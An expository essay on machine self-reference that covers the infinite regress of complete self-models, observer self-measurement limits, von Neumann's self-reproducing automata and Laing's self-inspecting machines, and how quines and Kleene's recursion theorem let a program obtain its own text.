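# Self-reference and self-prediction in machines: infinite regress and external memory

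## Why a complete self-model seems to need infinitely many copies

Self-reference in machines is a machine's use of a description of itself as data. Everyday software does this in a small way when a program looks up its own version number. Computability theory, the branch of mathematical logic that studies what step-by-step procedures can and cannot do, deals with the more demanding case of a machine that has its entire mechanism available as data and computes with it. The subject has its roots in self-reference in language. The sentence "This sentence is false" leads to a contradiction whether we take it to be true or false. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel used a related sentence, one that asserts its own unprovability, to prove that suitable mathematical systems have truths they cannot prove. In *My Short Course on Machine Self-Reference*, John Case asks whether machines can have complete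 knowledge of their own mechanism and use it in their decisions, or whether some paradox prevents this.

If a machine contained a complete model of itself, that model would have to include a model of itself, which would have to include another, without end. This infinite regress argument is sound for one kind of self-model but fails for several others. Telling them apart requires a few concepts from computing.

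### Programs, states and networks

A program is a finite list of instructions, and its data are whatever the instructions operate on. The standard formal model of this is the Turing machine, an idealised computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. It has a tape of squares, each blank or holding one symbol, and a head that reads and writes one square at a time. It also has a small number of internal states and a finite table of rules. For each state and symbol under the head, the table specifies what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. The tape has no end, but at any moment only finitely many squares hold a symbol.

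A small example has two rules: on a 1, move one square to the right; on a blank, write a 1 and stop. If the head starts at the left end of a row of 1s, the machine lengthens the row by one. The rules are the same whether the row has three 1s or three million. But a record of the machine halfway through its run has to give the contents of the tape, the position of the head and the internal state. Written out square by square, the record for the longer row takes about three million symbols, and it goes out of date at the next step.

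Turing also showed that one machine can carry out the computations of any other. This universal machine's tape holds another machine's rule table, in a suitable code, along with that machine's data. At each step, the universal machine looks up the rule that applies and carries it out on the data. A program is therefore a text that another program, or the same one, can read. In *Physical Unknowables*, Karl Svozil quotes Turing's remark that a person with paper, pencil and eraser who strictly follows written rules "is in effect a universal computer".

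In neural networks, the division between program, running state and data is a little different. A network takes in numbers, multiplies and adds them in many successive layers, and outputs other numbers. The multipliers are its parameters, or weights, which training sets and which stay fixed in use. The temporary numbers it computes while processing an input are its activations. A language model is a network that takes in a text and computes how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word, is. The software around it picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The text that the model can read is its context. The parameters, together with the code that fixes how to combine them, correspond to the program, the activations to the running state, and the context to data. Since the context is outside both the parameters and the activations, it is an external store, meaning a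 record that a system can read but that is not part of the mechanism reading it.

### Having a description, predicting, reporting

"Self-knowledge" in a machine can mean at least three things. A self-description is a complete, static text of the machine's program or wiring from which someone could rebuild it. Self-prediction is computing what the machine will do before it does it. A self-report is a statement the machine makes about its own actions, dispositions or internal states.

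Having a self-description is different from being able to predict or report one's own behaviour. Suppose an engineer stores a scan of a factory controller's circuit diagram on the controller's own memory chip. The controller now has a self-description, but if its program never opens the file, it predicts and reports nothing. Even a program that does read its own text may be unable to work out what it will do, because no general procedure can determine from a program's text whether the program will ever stop. Prediction and reporting are also possible without a self-description. Case's example is a person who knows that he is grumpy on 85 per cent of mornings, though he has no wiring diagram of his brain.

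A self-report can also be true by luck. A programmer might write a twelve-line program that prints the fixed sentence "This program has twelve lines". If she adds a line, it still prints "twelve". A program that counted its own lines before printing would print "thirteen" after the same change. The second program's report is grounded, meaning that the fact causes the report, so the report would change if the fact did. A single true report isn't enough to show that it is grounded. To find out, one has to change the fact and see whether the report changes.

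A self-model is any representation a machine has of itself, and self-models come at different levels. Case calls the complete wiring diagram a low-level self-model. Higher-level ones describe what the machine tends to do. His example for a machine is "I compute a strictly increasing mathematical function", meaning a function whose output rises whenever its input rises. This is true of a program that doubles its input and of one that adds three, so it describes the machine's behaviour without specifying how the machine works.

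Case considers the low-level model more basic because a machine with a powerful and correct mathematical theory may be able to prove higher-level facts from its own wiring diagram. For the doubling program, one line proves that the function is strictly increasing, since 2(*n* + 1) is 2*n* + 2, which is greater than 2*n*. But this approach won't always work, because no method can determine for every program whether its function is strictly increasing. People also don't get their higher-level self-knowledge this way. According to Case, they see only the part of their inner machinery that began as sense data, and nothing of their neural net or synaptic chemistry.

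A model at any level can also be either a static description of the machine or a record of its running state. A low-level model of the two-rule machine might be its two rules or the full contents of the tape at step 1,000. People who speak of a "complete" self-model often do not specify which they mean, and much of the regress argument's force comes from switching between the two meanings.

### The regress

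Case draws the argument as a box inside a box inside a box. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. Suppose a machine M contains a complete model of M.
2. The model is complete, so it depicts every part of M. The model is one of those parts, so the model depicts itself.
3. That inner depiction is complete as well, so it contains a depiction of itself in turn.
4. No depiction in the series can be the last, since a last one would leave something out.
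5. M therefore has infinitely many parts. A machine has only finitely many, so M is no machine, and the supposition was false.

Designers of self-copying machines face the same difficulty. In *Scientific American* in 2001, Moshe Sipper and James Reggia compare it to asking an architect for a perfect blueprint of the architect's own studio. The blueprint hangs in the studio, so it must show a small blueprint, which must show a smaller one, and so on. If the architect leaves the spot empty, the builders will put up a studio with a blank space where the blueprint should be.

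The philosopher Josiah Royce worked out the structure more carefully around 1900, though he was not writing about machines. In the Supplementary Essay to *The World and the Individual*, he imagines a map of England drawn on a smoothed, level piece of English ground, exact down to the smallest marking, natural or artificial. Because the map is itself a marking on the surface of England, it must appear on the map at reduced size, along with its contents, which include the map again. If an observer with perfect sight found a last map in the series, with no map inside it, they would know that the map was not exact.

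If the country is 500 kilometres long and the scale is one to a thousand, the map is 500 metres long, the map on the map half a metre, the next half a millimetre, the next half a micrometre, and the next half a nanometre, which is a few atoms across. The sixth map would be smaller than an atom. Royce conceded that no one could build such a map and that space would have to be infinitely divisible. He also noticed that the nested maps close in on a single point whose position can be calculated. If the map begins 200 kilometres from the southern end of the country, the place *x* kilometres from that end appears on the map at 200 + *x*/1000. The only point that lies exactly under its own image satisfies *x* = 200 + *x*/1000, which puts it about 200.2 kilometres from the southern end.

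Royce used the endless series in the opposite way from Case. He adopted the mathematician Richard Dedekind's definition, by which a collection is infinite if its members can be paired one to one with the members of a proper part of it (a part that leaves something out). The whole numbers meet this definition because each number *n* pairs with the even number 2*n*. No finite collection meets it. Five things, for example, cannot be paired one to one with four of them. Both Royce and Case accept that anything containing an exact, part-for-part picture of the whole of itself is infinite. They differ only in how they apply this claim. Royce welcomed such systems and thought that the Self, in its complete expression, had to be one. Case begins with finite machines and concludes that they contain no such picture.

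### Always one comment behind

The regress looks much less alarming when it is spread out over time, as in Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Ryle argued that commenting on an action is itself an action, and that a comment cannot be about itself. A person's commentary on his own actions therefore always leaves out that commentary, and is in Ryle's phrase "logically condemned to eternal penultimacy". He gives the example of a singing-master who mocks a pupil by parodying each word the pupil sings. If the master tries to parody every word he himself utters, including the parodies, he never gets past the first word of the song. Ryle's diarist has a similar problem, because no entry yet records the writing of his last one.

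Yet a later comment can include whatever an earlier one omits. The series of comments is finite at any given time, but it can always be extended. Each omission is filled in only after a delay, and the delay can grow. Laurence Sterne's fictional autobiographer Tristram Shandy, whose predicament Svozil recounts in *Physical Unknowables*, can publish two volumes of his life a year, but they cover far less time than he spends writing them, so he falls further behind the longer he writes.

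Ryle applied the point to predicting one's own actions. A person making such a prediction cannot take the act of predicting into account, but their state of mind just before acting may well affect what they do, so they overlook at least one relevant fact. Ryle held that somebody else may still be able to predict the person's conduct, and that the person can explain it afterwards.

Ryle's principle is too strong as a claim about every kind of self-commentary, because a comment can often state particular facts about itself. "This sentence has five words" is a correct comment on itself, and a program can write a log line that gives its own length and time of writing. A comment cannot, in general, give a full chronicle of everything, including its own making. Some predictions also remain correct when the predictor takes them into account. Someone who foresees that he will say "yes", and says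 it for that reason, has overlooked nothing that matters.

### Counting states

Step 2 of the regress assumes that a model has a separate piece for each piece of the machine. This is seldom true of a description of how a machine works. The phrase "a row of a thousand identical memory cells" covers a thousand parts in a few words. But if each cell can independently hold a 0 or a 1, no phrase of fixed length will cover every arrangement. In this case, the argument can be made exactly, without an infinite series.

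Suppose a machine has *n* bits of memory and its self-model is held in *k* of them, where *k* is smaller than *n*. The whole machine can be in 2^*n* different states, but the part holding the self-model can be in only 2^*k*. Some states of the whole must therefore share the same state of the part, and nobody could tell them apart by examining only that part. If all combinations of bits can occur, each state of the part goes with exactly 2^(*n* − *k*) states of the whole.

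Suppose a machine has eight bits, five for work and three for a record of its own state. The machine has 256 possible states, but the record has only 8 values. Each value is compatible with 32 states, one for each setting of the working bits, so the record can't identify which one the machine is in. A seven-bit record would still leave two possible states for each value, and an eight-bit record would take up the whole machine. Adding memory does not help either. With five working bits and an eight-bit record, the machine has thirteen bits, and each record value is still compatible with 32 states, because the added bits multiply the number of machine states and the number of record values by the same factor.

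This may seem to prove too much, since eight bits of record are enough to hold a copy of five working bits. In the simplest case, four bits do the work and the other four copy them. As long as the copying is perfect, the machine visits only 16 of its 256 states, such as 0110 0110 and 1011 1011, and anyone who reads the last four bits can write down all eight. The record doesn't need a copy of itself, because the reader can already see its contents. So the regress does not start, although the model is inside the machine and is complete for every state the machine visits.

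In the other 240 states, the copy does not match the working bits. If the first working bit changes from 1 to 0, the machine passes from 1011 1011 to 0011 1011 until the copying catches up. The last four bits are the same in both states, so they cannot show whether the copy is current or stale. A part can mirror the rest of a machine if the design guarantees it, but the part's own contents cannot show whether the guarantee has held. A small record can still hold each bit of the machine in turn, because the bound applies only to holding all of them at once.

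### Observers inside the system

Thomas Breuer proved a more general version in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (1995). He showed that no observer can distinguish all present states of a system that contains the observer. The theorem applies to both classical and quantum systems, whether they evolve deterministically or partly by chance. The observer can be a person, an instrument, or a block of memory.

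Mayburov's *Quantum measurements, Information, and Dual States Representations* restates the assumptions behind the theorem. A measurement maps states of the system under study to states of the observer, so whatever the observer learns must show up in the observer's own state. When the observer is part of that system, the observer's state is what remains of the state of the whole after one ignores everything else, just as 101 is what remains of 01100101 if one looks only at the last three bits. Two states of the whole that differ only in what one ignores therefore leave the observer in the same state. Because the theorem relies on which states agree on the observer, rather than on how many states there are, it also applies where counting fails. For example, a pendulum has infinitely many possible positions, and by Dedekind's definition an infinite collection can be paired off with part of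 itself, so comparing numbers of states proves nothing about the pendulum.

The theorem applies only to *present* states, and it rules out only distinguishing *all* of them. An observer might still distinguish a great many, perhaps all that ever matter in practice. Breuer also derived a corollary for quantum physics, that observers cannot measure the EPR correlations (named after Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen) between themselves and an outside system. How far the quantum consequences go is contested. Mayburov accepts the theorem but argues that its main condition fails in his dual-state formalism, and that there an observer can tell from inside whether a system is in a superposition of several possibilities or in just one of them. This dispute doesn't affect ordinary digital machines.

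In *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* (2024), Fields, Glazebrook and Levin prove a newer theorem that starts from a generic model of physical interaction and also severely restricts self-observation and self-representation. In particular, they find that the restriction remains even if more capacity is added to a meta-level component, one that monitors or controls the rest of the system, and the thirteen-bit machine is a small instance of this.

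In *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, Svozil (2016) also places observers inside the world they observe, but the obstacle is that observing something changes it. He represents the change by a function δ that turns each possible outcome of a measurement into a different one, so δ has no fixed point. Let *g*(*a*, *b*) be the outcome of applying measurement *b* to item *a*, where both are on a list of the available measurements. Define a new measurement *u* whose outcome on each *a* is δ(*g*(*a*, *a*)). If *u* were already on the list, as item *c*, its outcome on itself would be *g*(*c*, *c*) by the list and δ(*g*(*c*, *c*)) by definition. These cannot be equal, because δ changes every outcome. So *u* is not on the list, and there is a self-inspection that no available measurement carries out.

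The derivation is correct, but its conclusion depends on the premise about δ. Svozil allows that in classical physics the disturbance can be arbitrarily small. His example is a very light pendulum, the observer, coupled to a very heavy one, the object, so that the object hardly moves. In quantum physics the two must exchange at least one quantum of action, so the disturbance has a minimum size. An ordinary computer behaves classically for most purposes, since reading a bit of its memory leaves the bit unchanged. But the reading does change the register that receives the result, and that register is part of the state of the whole machine, so the problem of the eight bits arises again even without quantum mechanics.

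### Where the argument fails

Svozil also argues that a deterministic system capable of universal computation can contain a complete description of itself, though it is not omniscient, because parts of its behaviour remain unpredictable. This does not conflict with Breuer. The regress and the counting bound are good arguments against fitting a complete picture of the machine's whole current state inside a proper part of the machine, when that state may be any of the possible ones. They do not apply to Svozil's description, which is a program text. For example, the two rules of the row-lengthening machine describe its mechanism completely without specifying the tape's current contents, so they remain complete even when written on that tape. A program need not store its text in advance, because it can construct the text when needed, by a theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene.

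The argument also does not apply to partial models. Royce saw nothing puzzling about an ordinary map of England lying on English ground, since it shows coasts and towns but not itself. Case's strictly increasing function is a partial model in this sense. Such models can be useful. Case cites experiments by Bongard, Zykov and Lipson, published in *Science* in 2006, in which robots with models of themselves compensated for injuries that impaired their movement.

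The remaining way to avoid the regress is to put the copy outside the thing it copies. A perfect map of England drawn in France doesn't have to contain a map of itself, because the map isn't in England. Case uses this approach with a robot that copies its own mechanism from a mirror onto a board, and the mathematician John von Neumann used a similar one when he designed a machine that builds others from a separate description. But the regress returns if one counts the machine and its copy as a single system and asks for a complete picture of that system somewhere inside it, as it would for a map in France of both England and France.

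## Keeping the description outside the mechanism that reads it

Von Neumann arrived at self-description by thinking about manufacture. In lectures from December 1949, included in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), edited by Arthur Burks, he described two ideas that each seem obvious but contradict each other. The first is that living things produce offspring as complex as themselves. The second is that a machine that makes another machine must contain a complete description of the product, plus rules for building it, so it should be more complicated than anything it makes and could never build its equal. Von Neumann resolved the contradiction by separating the machine from its description and having the machine use the description in two different ways.

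### Constructor, copier, controller and tape

He imagined a machine floating in a container among a practically unlimited supply of loose parts. About a dozen kinds would be enough, including rigid bars, "muscles" that contract when they receive a signal, organs that weld or cut, and simple switching elements. The size of the parts matters. *Theoretical Background*, a chapter of a NASA study of self-replicating systems, gives the example of a robot that duplicates itself just by inserting a fuse into another robot. This is easy only because the parts already do nearly everything. A designer who started from single atoms would get lost in physics and chemistry before reaching any question about organisation.

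A string of binary digits can describe any machine made of these parts. Von Neumann stored the string in a chain of bars, with a side bar for a 1 and nothing for a 0. This chain is the machine's tape. It lists the steps for building a machine, one after another. The machine that uses it has three working parts:

- A, the constructor, takes a tape that describes any machine X and builds X from the loose parts.
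- B, the copier, takes any tape and duplicates it.
- C, the controller, switches A and B on in turn, attaches a tape to the newly built machine and cuts the pair loose.

None of the three can reproduce itself. The constructor produces machines without tapes, the copier produces only tapes, and the controller does little more than start the other two. Now give A + B + C a tape that describes A + B + C. One cycle then goes as follows:

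1. C starts B, which turns the one tape into three identical tapes.
2. C starts A, which follows one of the tapes, using it up on the way, and assembles a new A + B + C with an empty place for a tape.
3. C puts the second tape into the new machine and releases it. The third tape stays with the parent.

Two tapes would be enough to produce one complete offspring, but the parent would have no tape left and could not repeat the cycle. Sayama, in *On Self-Replication and the Halting Problem* (2007), writes D for A + B + C and I(D) for its tape, so that the whole process fits on one line:

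D + I(D) → {D + I(D)} + {D + I(D)}

### One tape, two uses

The tape describes the constructor, the copier and the controller. In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a 1948 lecture, von Neumann specifies that it also describes the place where a tape goes. It does not describe what is in that place. The constructor therefore leaves the place blank, as the builders of Sipper and Reggia's studio would, but the copier then fills it with a copy of the tape. The copier needs no description of the tape because it duplicates the tape itself, mark by mark, whatever the marks mean.

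The second use is necessary because the tape cannot describe itself as well as A + B + C. Suppose describing A + B + C takes *n* symbols. If the tape also had to list its own squares, with at least one symbol for each, a tape *L* squares long would have to hold at least *n* + *L* symbols, but it has room for only *L*. Lengthening the tape does not help, because each added square must also be listed. A copier, however, can be the same size however long the tape is, and the *n* symbols already cover it.

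According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of the first self-reproducing machines, this double use avoids the infinite regress. Rocha (2025) explains in *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* that cells do something similar. Ribosomes translate the genetic text into proteins, while polymerases duplicate the DNA without translating it. Von Neumann proposed his scheme several years before Watson and Crick worked out the structure of DNA in 1953.

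Von Neumann described C as a controller for any machine X, then let X be a machine that includes C. He argued that this is not circular, because he had defined A and B exactly before he chose an X and had defined C in terms that fit every X. The construction is not circular either, because D is complete, with its empty slot, before anyone makes the tape, and inserting the tape does not alter D. If it did, for example by requiring a new bracket to hold the tape in place, the description on the tape would be false as soon as it went in.

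Von Neumann also began, but never finished, a fully specified version on an infinite grid of square cells. Each cell is in one of 29 states, and its next state depends only on its present state and those of its four neighbours. The machine and its tape would have needed about 200,000 cells, according to *From Idea to Reality*, far more than computers of the time could handle. Umberto Pesavento and R. Nobili ran the first implementation in 1994, using a simplified design with three added cell states that let signals cross.

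Pesavento, in *An Implementation of von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine* (1995), shows how one tape can serve two purposes. The constructor scans the tape several times, with its internal connections set differently for each phase. While building, it reads the digits in groups of five, and the group 10101 makes the writing arm move up. While copying, it handles each digit separately, and the same 10101 makes the arm write alternate marks and blanks. One group, 11011, is an instruction in both phases. It marks the two ends of the tape and the boundary between the tape's main areas, and it makes the constructor change phase. The copier therefore does interpret the tape very slightly, because it must recognise this group.

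### The robot and the mirror

Case holds that a machine cannot contain a complete model of itself but can create one outside itself, either by a process like self-replication or with mirrors. He illustrates the mirror method with a robot that has a transparent front and faces a mirror and a writing board. The robot reads its internal mechanism in the mirror, corrects for the left-right reversal and draws what it sees on the board. *Machine Self-Reference*, Case's short web introduction, adds that the board can expand and that the robot also uses it for input, output and intermediate calculations. The robot draws its wiring or program, not its running state.

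Once the drawing is finished, the robot can do any computation on it that its builder has provided for. For instance, it can count its own components. It can also compare the drawing on the board with a diagram someone shows it, and answer 1 if they match perfectly and 0 if they don't.

Case also has a machine use the size of its own description. Suppose the description is 1,000 bits long, and the robot is built to accept every whole number up to 2^1000 and reject every larger one. The accepted numbers form a finite set, but a list of them would have more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. Instead of storing the list, the robot measures its drawing, computes 2 to the power of that length and compares the result with the number it is given. The same design works with any other computable function of the length, however fast it grows.

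### Supplied descriptions and self-inspection

Case's robot gets its description by looking at itself, whereas von Neumann's machine starts with one. Von Neumann had considered inspection too. A machine tool could search over any object, including itself, list the parts and their connections, and build a copy from the list. He preferred to start from the list because every known way of copying an object by inspection has to produce one anyway. A tape is also much easier to copy than a machine, because it runs from one end to the other, while a machine's parts connect in all directions and it is hard even to keep track of which ones have been recorded. Inspection was impossible on his cell grid, because a machine there has no general way to determine the state of an unfamiliar cell.

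In the 1970s, Richard Laing designed machines without this limitation. They can identify every kind of part machines are made of and examine an existing machine without dismantling it. *Theoretical Background* describes a scheme he published in 1976 for a machine that has no stored description of itself. A built-in routine first constructs a small, partly independent analyser. The analyser moves over the original machine, identifies each component and its location, and reports back. The machine then builds a duplicate from the report.

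Self-inspection can work despite the old objection that the perceiving organ can't perceive itself and so leaves a gap in the description. Laing's machine makes the analyser that inspects it, so the analyser need not appear in the description. The analyser records the machine's routine for making analysers along with everything else, and the duplicate can use that routine to make its own. Several perceiving organs could also share the work, each recording what another misses. In Case's version, the robot sees its own eye in a mirror. The related saying that the part cannot comprehend the whole is true at most of comprehension in a single act, since a part can examine the whole piece by piece.

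The two methods differ in what connects the description to the machine. Von Neumann's constructor follows any tape in the right code, even one that describes another machine. Living cells are similar in that they follow the genetic instructions a virus brings in, and so make more viruses. A supplied tape is accurate only if the designer or parent machine that made it paired it with the right mechanism. Laing's method derives the description from the mechanism itself. If a component changes, the next inspection yields a different description, and a self-report based on that description is grounded, provided that the analyser identifies the parts correctly. However, inspection is more complicated, and the NASA chapter recommends the stored program as the central strategy for real replicating machines. It treats the alternatives as useful mainly for the abilities they suggest, such as self-diagnosis.

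### How a stored description goes wrong

A tape describes its machine at rest, giving the resting state of each cell. Burks (1969), in *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata*, explains that the constructor on the cell grid builds only machines that are "initially quiescent", with no signals travelling through them. The parent then starts the finished offspring with a pulse. From that moment, the tape still describes the offspring's wiring correctly but no longer gives its full state.

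A critic quoted in Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) thinks that the restriction to quiescent machines obscured a real difficulty, which is that a constructor may be able to build many machines but not itself. The worry is reasonable, since Burks gives examples of cell patterns that no constructor on the grid can produce. It took a detailed design to show that a universal constructor can start out quiescent and is therefore one of the machines it can build.

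The wiring can change too. If a component of von Neumann's machine breaks but the machine can still reproduce, the offspring gets a working component, because the tape has not changed. As Rocha stresses, offspring inherit changes to the description but not changes to the parent's body. An out-of-date tape is therefore an advantage for reproduction, but a machine that relied on it for self-reports would report that the broken component works.

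A machine that can both read a stored description of itself and inspect itself can compare the results, and *Theoretical Background* suggests that in some cases it could then repair itself. If the two differed, the comparison alone would not show whether a component had broken or the stored description had changed. Such a machine could also build its duplicate from the inspected description instead of the stored one, but the duplicate would then inherit any changes the machine had undergone, including damage.

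Errors in the tape have different effects from damage to the machine. Von Neumann considered a machine with an extra component F, which does some other job, and a tape that describes A + B + C + F. Suppose a random change makes the tape describe F′ instead of F. The machine still has F, so the tape no longer describes it correctly. But its offspring has F′ and a copy of the altered tape, so machine and tape match again in that generation and every later one. A perfect match between a machine and its description is therefore no evidence that the description is unaltered. If the change falls in the part of the tape that describes A, B or C, the offspring is sterile. Von Neumann's design doesn't protect against any of these errors, and Pesavento gives its lack of fault tolerance as one reason it is a poor model of living things.

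A tape is also useless without a constructor that can already read it, even if the tape describes that constructor. The constructor can't acquire this ability by reading the tape, since it would need the ability first. It can read because its wiring embodies a code that links patterns of digits to building steps. A constructor with a different code would build a different machine from the same tape, or no machine at all. In the genetic code, for example, the triplet UAA means "stop". Rocha argues that organisms would probably not survive changes to such assignments, and that this is very likely why the code hardly varies across life on Earth.

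The code also limits what a "complete" description includes. Von Neumann's tape can specify where a muscle goes but not how it contracts. He conceded in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* that by taking the parts for granted he had left out half of the problem, perhaps the more important half.

### Counting the tape as part of the machine

Whether the tape is external depends on where one draws the machine's boundary. In the 1948 lecture, von Neumann calls the machine A + B + C alone D, and calls D with its tape inserted E. The tape is outside D but inside E, and E is what reproduces. He may therefore seem to have only moved the regress. E contains a description of D, but if E is the machine, a complete self-description should describe E.

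If a self-description has to be a text from which one could rebuild the machine, the tape meets the requirement for E as well. Following its instructions produces D with an empty slot, and copying the tape into that slot produces E, so a second tape would have nothing left to describe. The regress returns only if the tape has to depict each of E's parts separately, including every mark on the tape, which the sum of *n* and *L* already rules out. The construction works because the tape doesn't have to spell out its own contents and a copier supplies them, whether or not the tape is inside the machine's casing.

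In a second version of his robot, Case moves the boundary by attaching the mirror and board to the transparent front. He also makes the surface adjustable, so that it can reflect more light or let more through. The robot can then control how much it looks at the outside world and how much at images of its own mechanism. Case intends this as an idealised picture of the part of human consciousness that models itself. The board is now part of the robot, but the robot can still compute exactly what it could before from a drawing of the mechanism behind the board. A drawing used to rebuild the new robot would also have to include the board as a blank component, as von Neumann's tape includes the empty slot. The drawing would still not show itself, so Case's claim that no machine can contain a complete model of itself holds for exact pictures but not for descriptions used to rebuild the machine.

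The endless series in von Neumann's scheme runs through time, as E builds another E, which builds another. Each one is finite and needs only a single tape for its offspring, and the first act of reproduction is complete whether or not a second follows. A machine can safely hold its own description, but some uses of that description never end. Sayama points out that the same series causes trouble when the machine simulates instead of building. If a program predicts what it will do with its own description by simulating itself at work on it, the simulated program begins a simulation of its own, and so on, and the original program never produces an answer.

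The machine doesn't even need a separate tape. *Theoretical Background* describes a variant by Thatcher, based partly on earlier work by Lee, in which built-in circuits, when stimulated, write a description of the rest of the machine into its memory. These circuits are so simple that the machine can infer their design from what they wrote and add it to the description. Programs can obtain their own complete text in much the same way, without a tape or a mirror.

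## How a program can obtain its own text

A program cannot print its own text just by putting that text between quotation marks and adding an instruction to print it, because the added instruction makes a new, longer program. In the programming language Python, `print('hello')` prints the word hello. The program `print("print('hello')")` prints the text of that first program, but not its own. A third program can print the second, a fourth can print the third, and so on without end. The word `print`, two brackets and two quotation marks come to nine characters, so a program of this form is always at least nine characters longer than its output.

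A program can print more text than it stores, because it can compute the rest. One short line of Python, for example, can print a million digits. Von Neumann's worry about size is therefore unfounded for machines that print descriptions, although lecture slides from Harvey Mudd College raise it again for them. A program that prints itself has to compute the part of its text that it cannot store.

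### A working quine

This program does it:

`c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)`

Such a program is a quine. Douglas Hofstadter introduced the term in 1979, after the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's work on indirect self-reference, as *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) recounts. The quine runs as follows:

1. The first statement stores a string, meaning a piece of text, under the name `c`. The string is `c = %r; print(c %% c)`, which has 21 characters.
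2. The second statement computes `c % c`. Between a string and a value, the sign `%` tells Python to fill the gaps in the string with the value. The gap here is `%r`, which Python replaces with the value as a programmer would type it, quotation marks included. The doubled `%%` stands for a single percent sign.
3. Here the string with the gap and the value that fills it are both `c`. The result starts with `c = `, continues with the 21 characters of `c` between quotation marks, and ends with `; print(c % c)`. These pieces have 4, 23 and 14 characters.
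4. Python prints the resulting 41 characters, which are the program.

The string is the program's data half, and `print(c % c)` is its instruction half. The data half contains the text of the instructions, with a gap where its own text belongs. The instruction half uses the string both as the template and as the text that fills the gap, much as von Neumann's machine both follows its tape and copies it. Ken Thompson's self-printing program, used as an illustration in *The Recursion Theorem* (Minea, 2019), has the same two halves. Its data half is a long table of characters that represents the body of the program, and its instruction half is code that prints the table and the body.

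The quine never inspects itself. If someone adds the comment `# new`, which Python ignores, at the end of the line, the program still prints the old 41 characters. The original output was therefore a correct self-description but not a grounded one, because changing the instructions did not change it. If the comment goes just before the string's closing quotation mark instead, the program prints a text with the comment in both places. This text differs from the program that printed it, but it is also a quine. An error in von Neumann's tape has the same effect.

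### The same construction on a tape

Python's gap-filling is convenient but not essential. *Algebra of Self-Expression* (Moss, 2023) gives a version in English for a person writing on a page. Let D be the instruction "put an instruction to write the page's current text in front of that text". If the page contains the word "sit", following D produces *write "sit", sit*. If it contains D, following D produces *write "D", D*, where the letter stands for the instruction's full wording. Now suppose someone starts with a blank page and follows these last two instructions. They first write D on the page. They then follow D, which puts an instruction to write D in front of it, so the page contains exactly the instructions they were given.

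Moss argues that all quines are "pretty much the same, except for inessential details". His proofs classify the quines in two small formal systems whose basic operation is to apply a program to its own text. He leaves out quines that fill gaps in a string, as the Python one does, so his claim about all quines is plausible but goes beyond what he proves.

A Turing machine can carry out the English version. University of Waterloo's *Recursion Theorem*, a set of course notes, builds one from three simple parts. For every string *s* there is a machine that writes *s* on the tape and stops. A fixed machine can take any *s* and work out the description of the machine that writes it. Another fixed machine can take the descriptions of two machines and produce the description of a single machine that runs one after the other. The self-printing machine consists of A followed by B:

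1. A writes the description of B on the blank tape.
2. B reads the text it finds there and works out the description of the machine that writes that text. This machine is A.
3. B joins the two descriptions and leaves the description of A followed by B on the tape.

B uses a general method to construct, from any text, the description of a machine that writes that text. B therefore doesn't need to store A's description, which would require each machine to contain the other's. The designer can finish B first and then construct A from B's description. C. Y. Lee and J. W. Thatcher each published an explicit self-describing Turing machine in 1963.

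### Kleene's recursion theorem

Stephen Kleene proved that a program can use its own text in any computable way, not only print it. Moschovakis (2010) reports in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem* that Kleene stated and proved the result in the last two lines of a section of a short note from 1938. When students later asked how he had found the proof, he replied that he had just "fiddled around" with one of its assumptions.

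In Case's form, the theorem is that for every program *p* there is a program *e* such that, for every input *x*,

*e*(*x*) = *p*(*e*, *x*).

Here *p*(*e*, *x*) is what *p* computes when given the text of *e* and the input *x*. If one side of the equation never produces an answer, neither does the other. The program *p* specifies what to do with a program's text, and *e* does that with its own text. If *p* ignores *x* and outputs the text it receives, *e* is a quine.

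The proof needs one tool, a specialiser. It takes a program *q* with two inputs and a value *s*, and writes a program with one input that has *s* built in as the other. For example, from a program that multiplies two numbers and the value 3, it makes a program that triples its input. If spec(*q*, *s*) is the text it writes, then spec(*q*, *s*)(*x*) = *q*(*s*, *x*). In Jones (2013), in *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability*, the specialiser only has to delete the instruction that reads one input and insert a line that sets that input to *s*. The proof has three steps:

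1. Given *p*, write a program *r* with two inputs, *y* and *x*. It computes spec(*y*, *y*) and runs *p* on the result and *x*. So *r*(*y*, *x*) = *p*(spec(*y*, *y*), *x*).
2. Let *e* be spec(*r*, *r*), which is *r* with its own text built in as *y*.
3. Running *e* on *x* then amounts to running *r* on *r* and *x*. By step 1, this gives *p*(spec(*r*, *r*), *x*), and spec(*r*, *r*) is *e*. So *e*(*x*) = *p*(*e*, *x*).

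The construction is not circular, because the definition of *r* mentions only *p* and the specialiser, which already exist, and not *e*. The specialiser edits a text without running it, so computing spec(*r*, *r*) doesn't start a chain of programs that run each other. The finished *e* also has a data half, which is the text of *r* in quotation marks, and an instruction half, which consists of the instructions of *r*. These instructions rebuild *e* from the quoted text and then run *p*. The steps also give a procedure for constructing a suitable *e* from any *p*.

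The theorem lets a programmer use "my own text" anywhere in a program. Fenner (2024) explains in *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation* that it is as though the text were already on the machine's tape, although the machine produces it during the first part of its run.

### A program that recognises its own text

Case gives the example of a program that outputs 1 if its input is exactly its own text and 0 otherwise. A program that stored its whole text for the comparison would have to be longer than itself. Kleene's theorem avoids this problem. If *p* is a program that outputs 1 when its two inputs match and 0 when they don't, the theorem gives a program *e* that satisfies *e*(*x*) = *p*(*e*, *x*), so *e* outputs 1 when *x* is *e* and 0 otherwise.

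A small change to the quine gives a working version:

`c = 'c = %r; print(int(input() == c %% c))'; print(int(input() == c % c))`

This program builds its own text as the quine does, reads a line from the keyboard and compares the two. It prints 1 if they are the same and 0 if they differ by even a single space.

The program recognises a text rather than an individual, so it also prints 1 for the text of a duplicate on another computer. It prints 0 for a program that behaves the same way but uses the name `d` instead of `c`. Case's robot, which does the same with diagrams, has both limitations.

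### Outside memory, generation or both

The quine has 41 characters and its longest stored text has only 21, so it does not contain a finished copy of itself. Python creates the complete copy only after the program starts running, when it computes `c % c`, and holds it in the computer's working memory, which is not part of the program's text. The regress might stop because the copy is outside the program, or because the program generates the copy instead of storing it.

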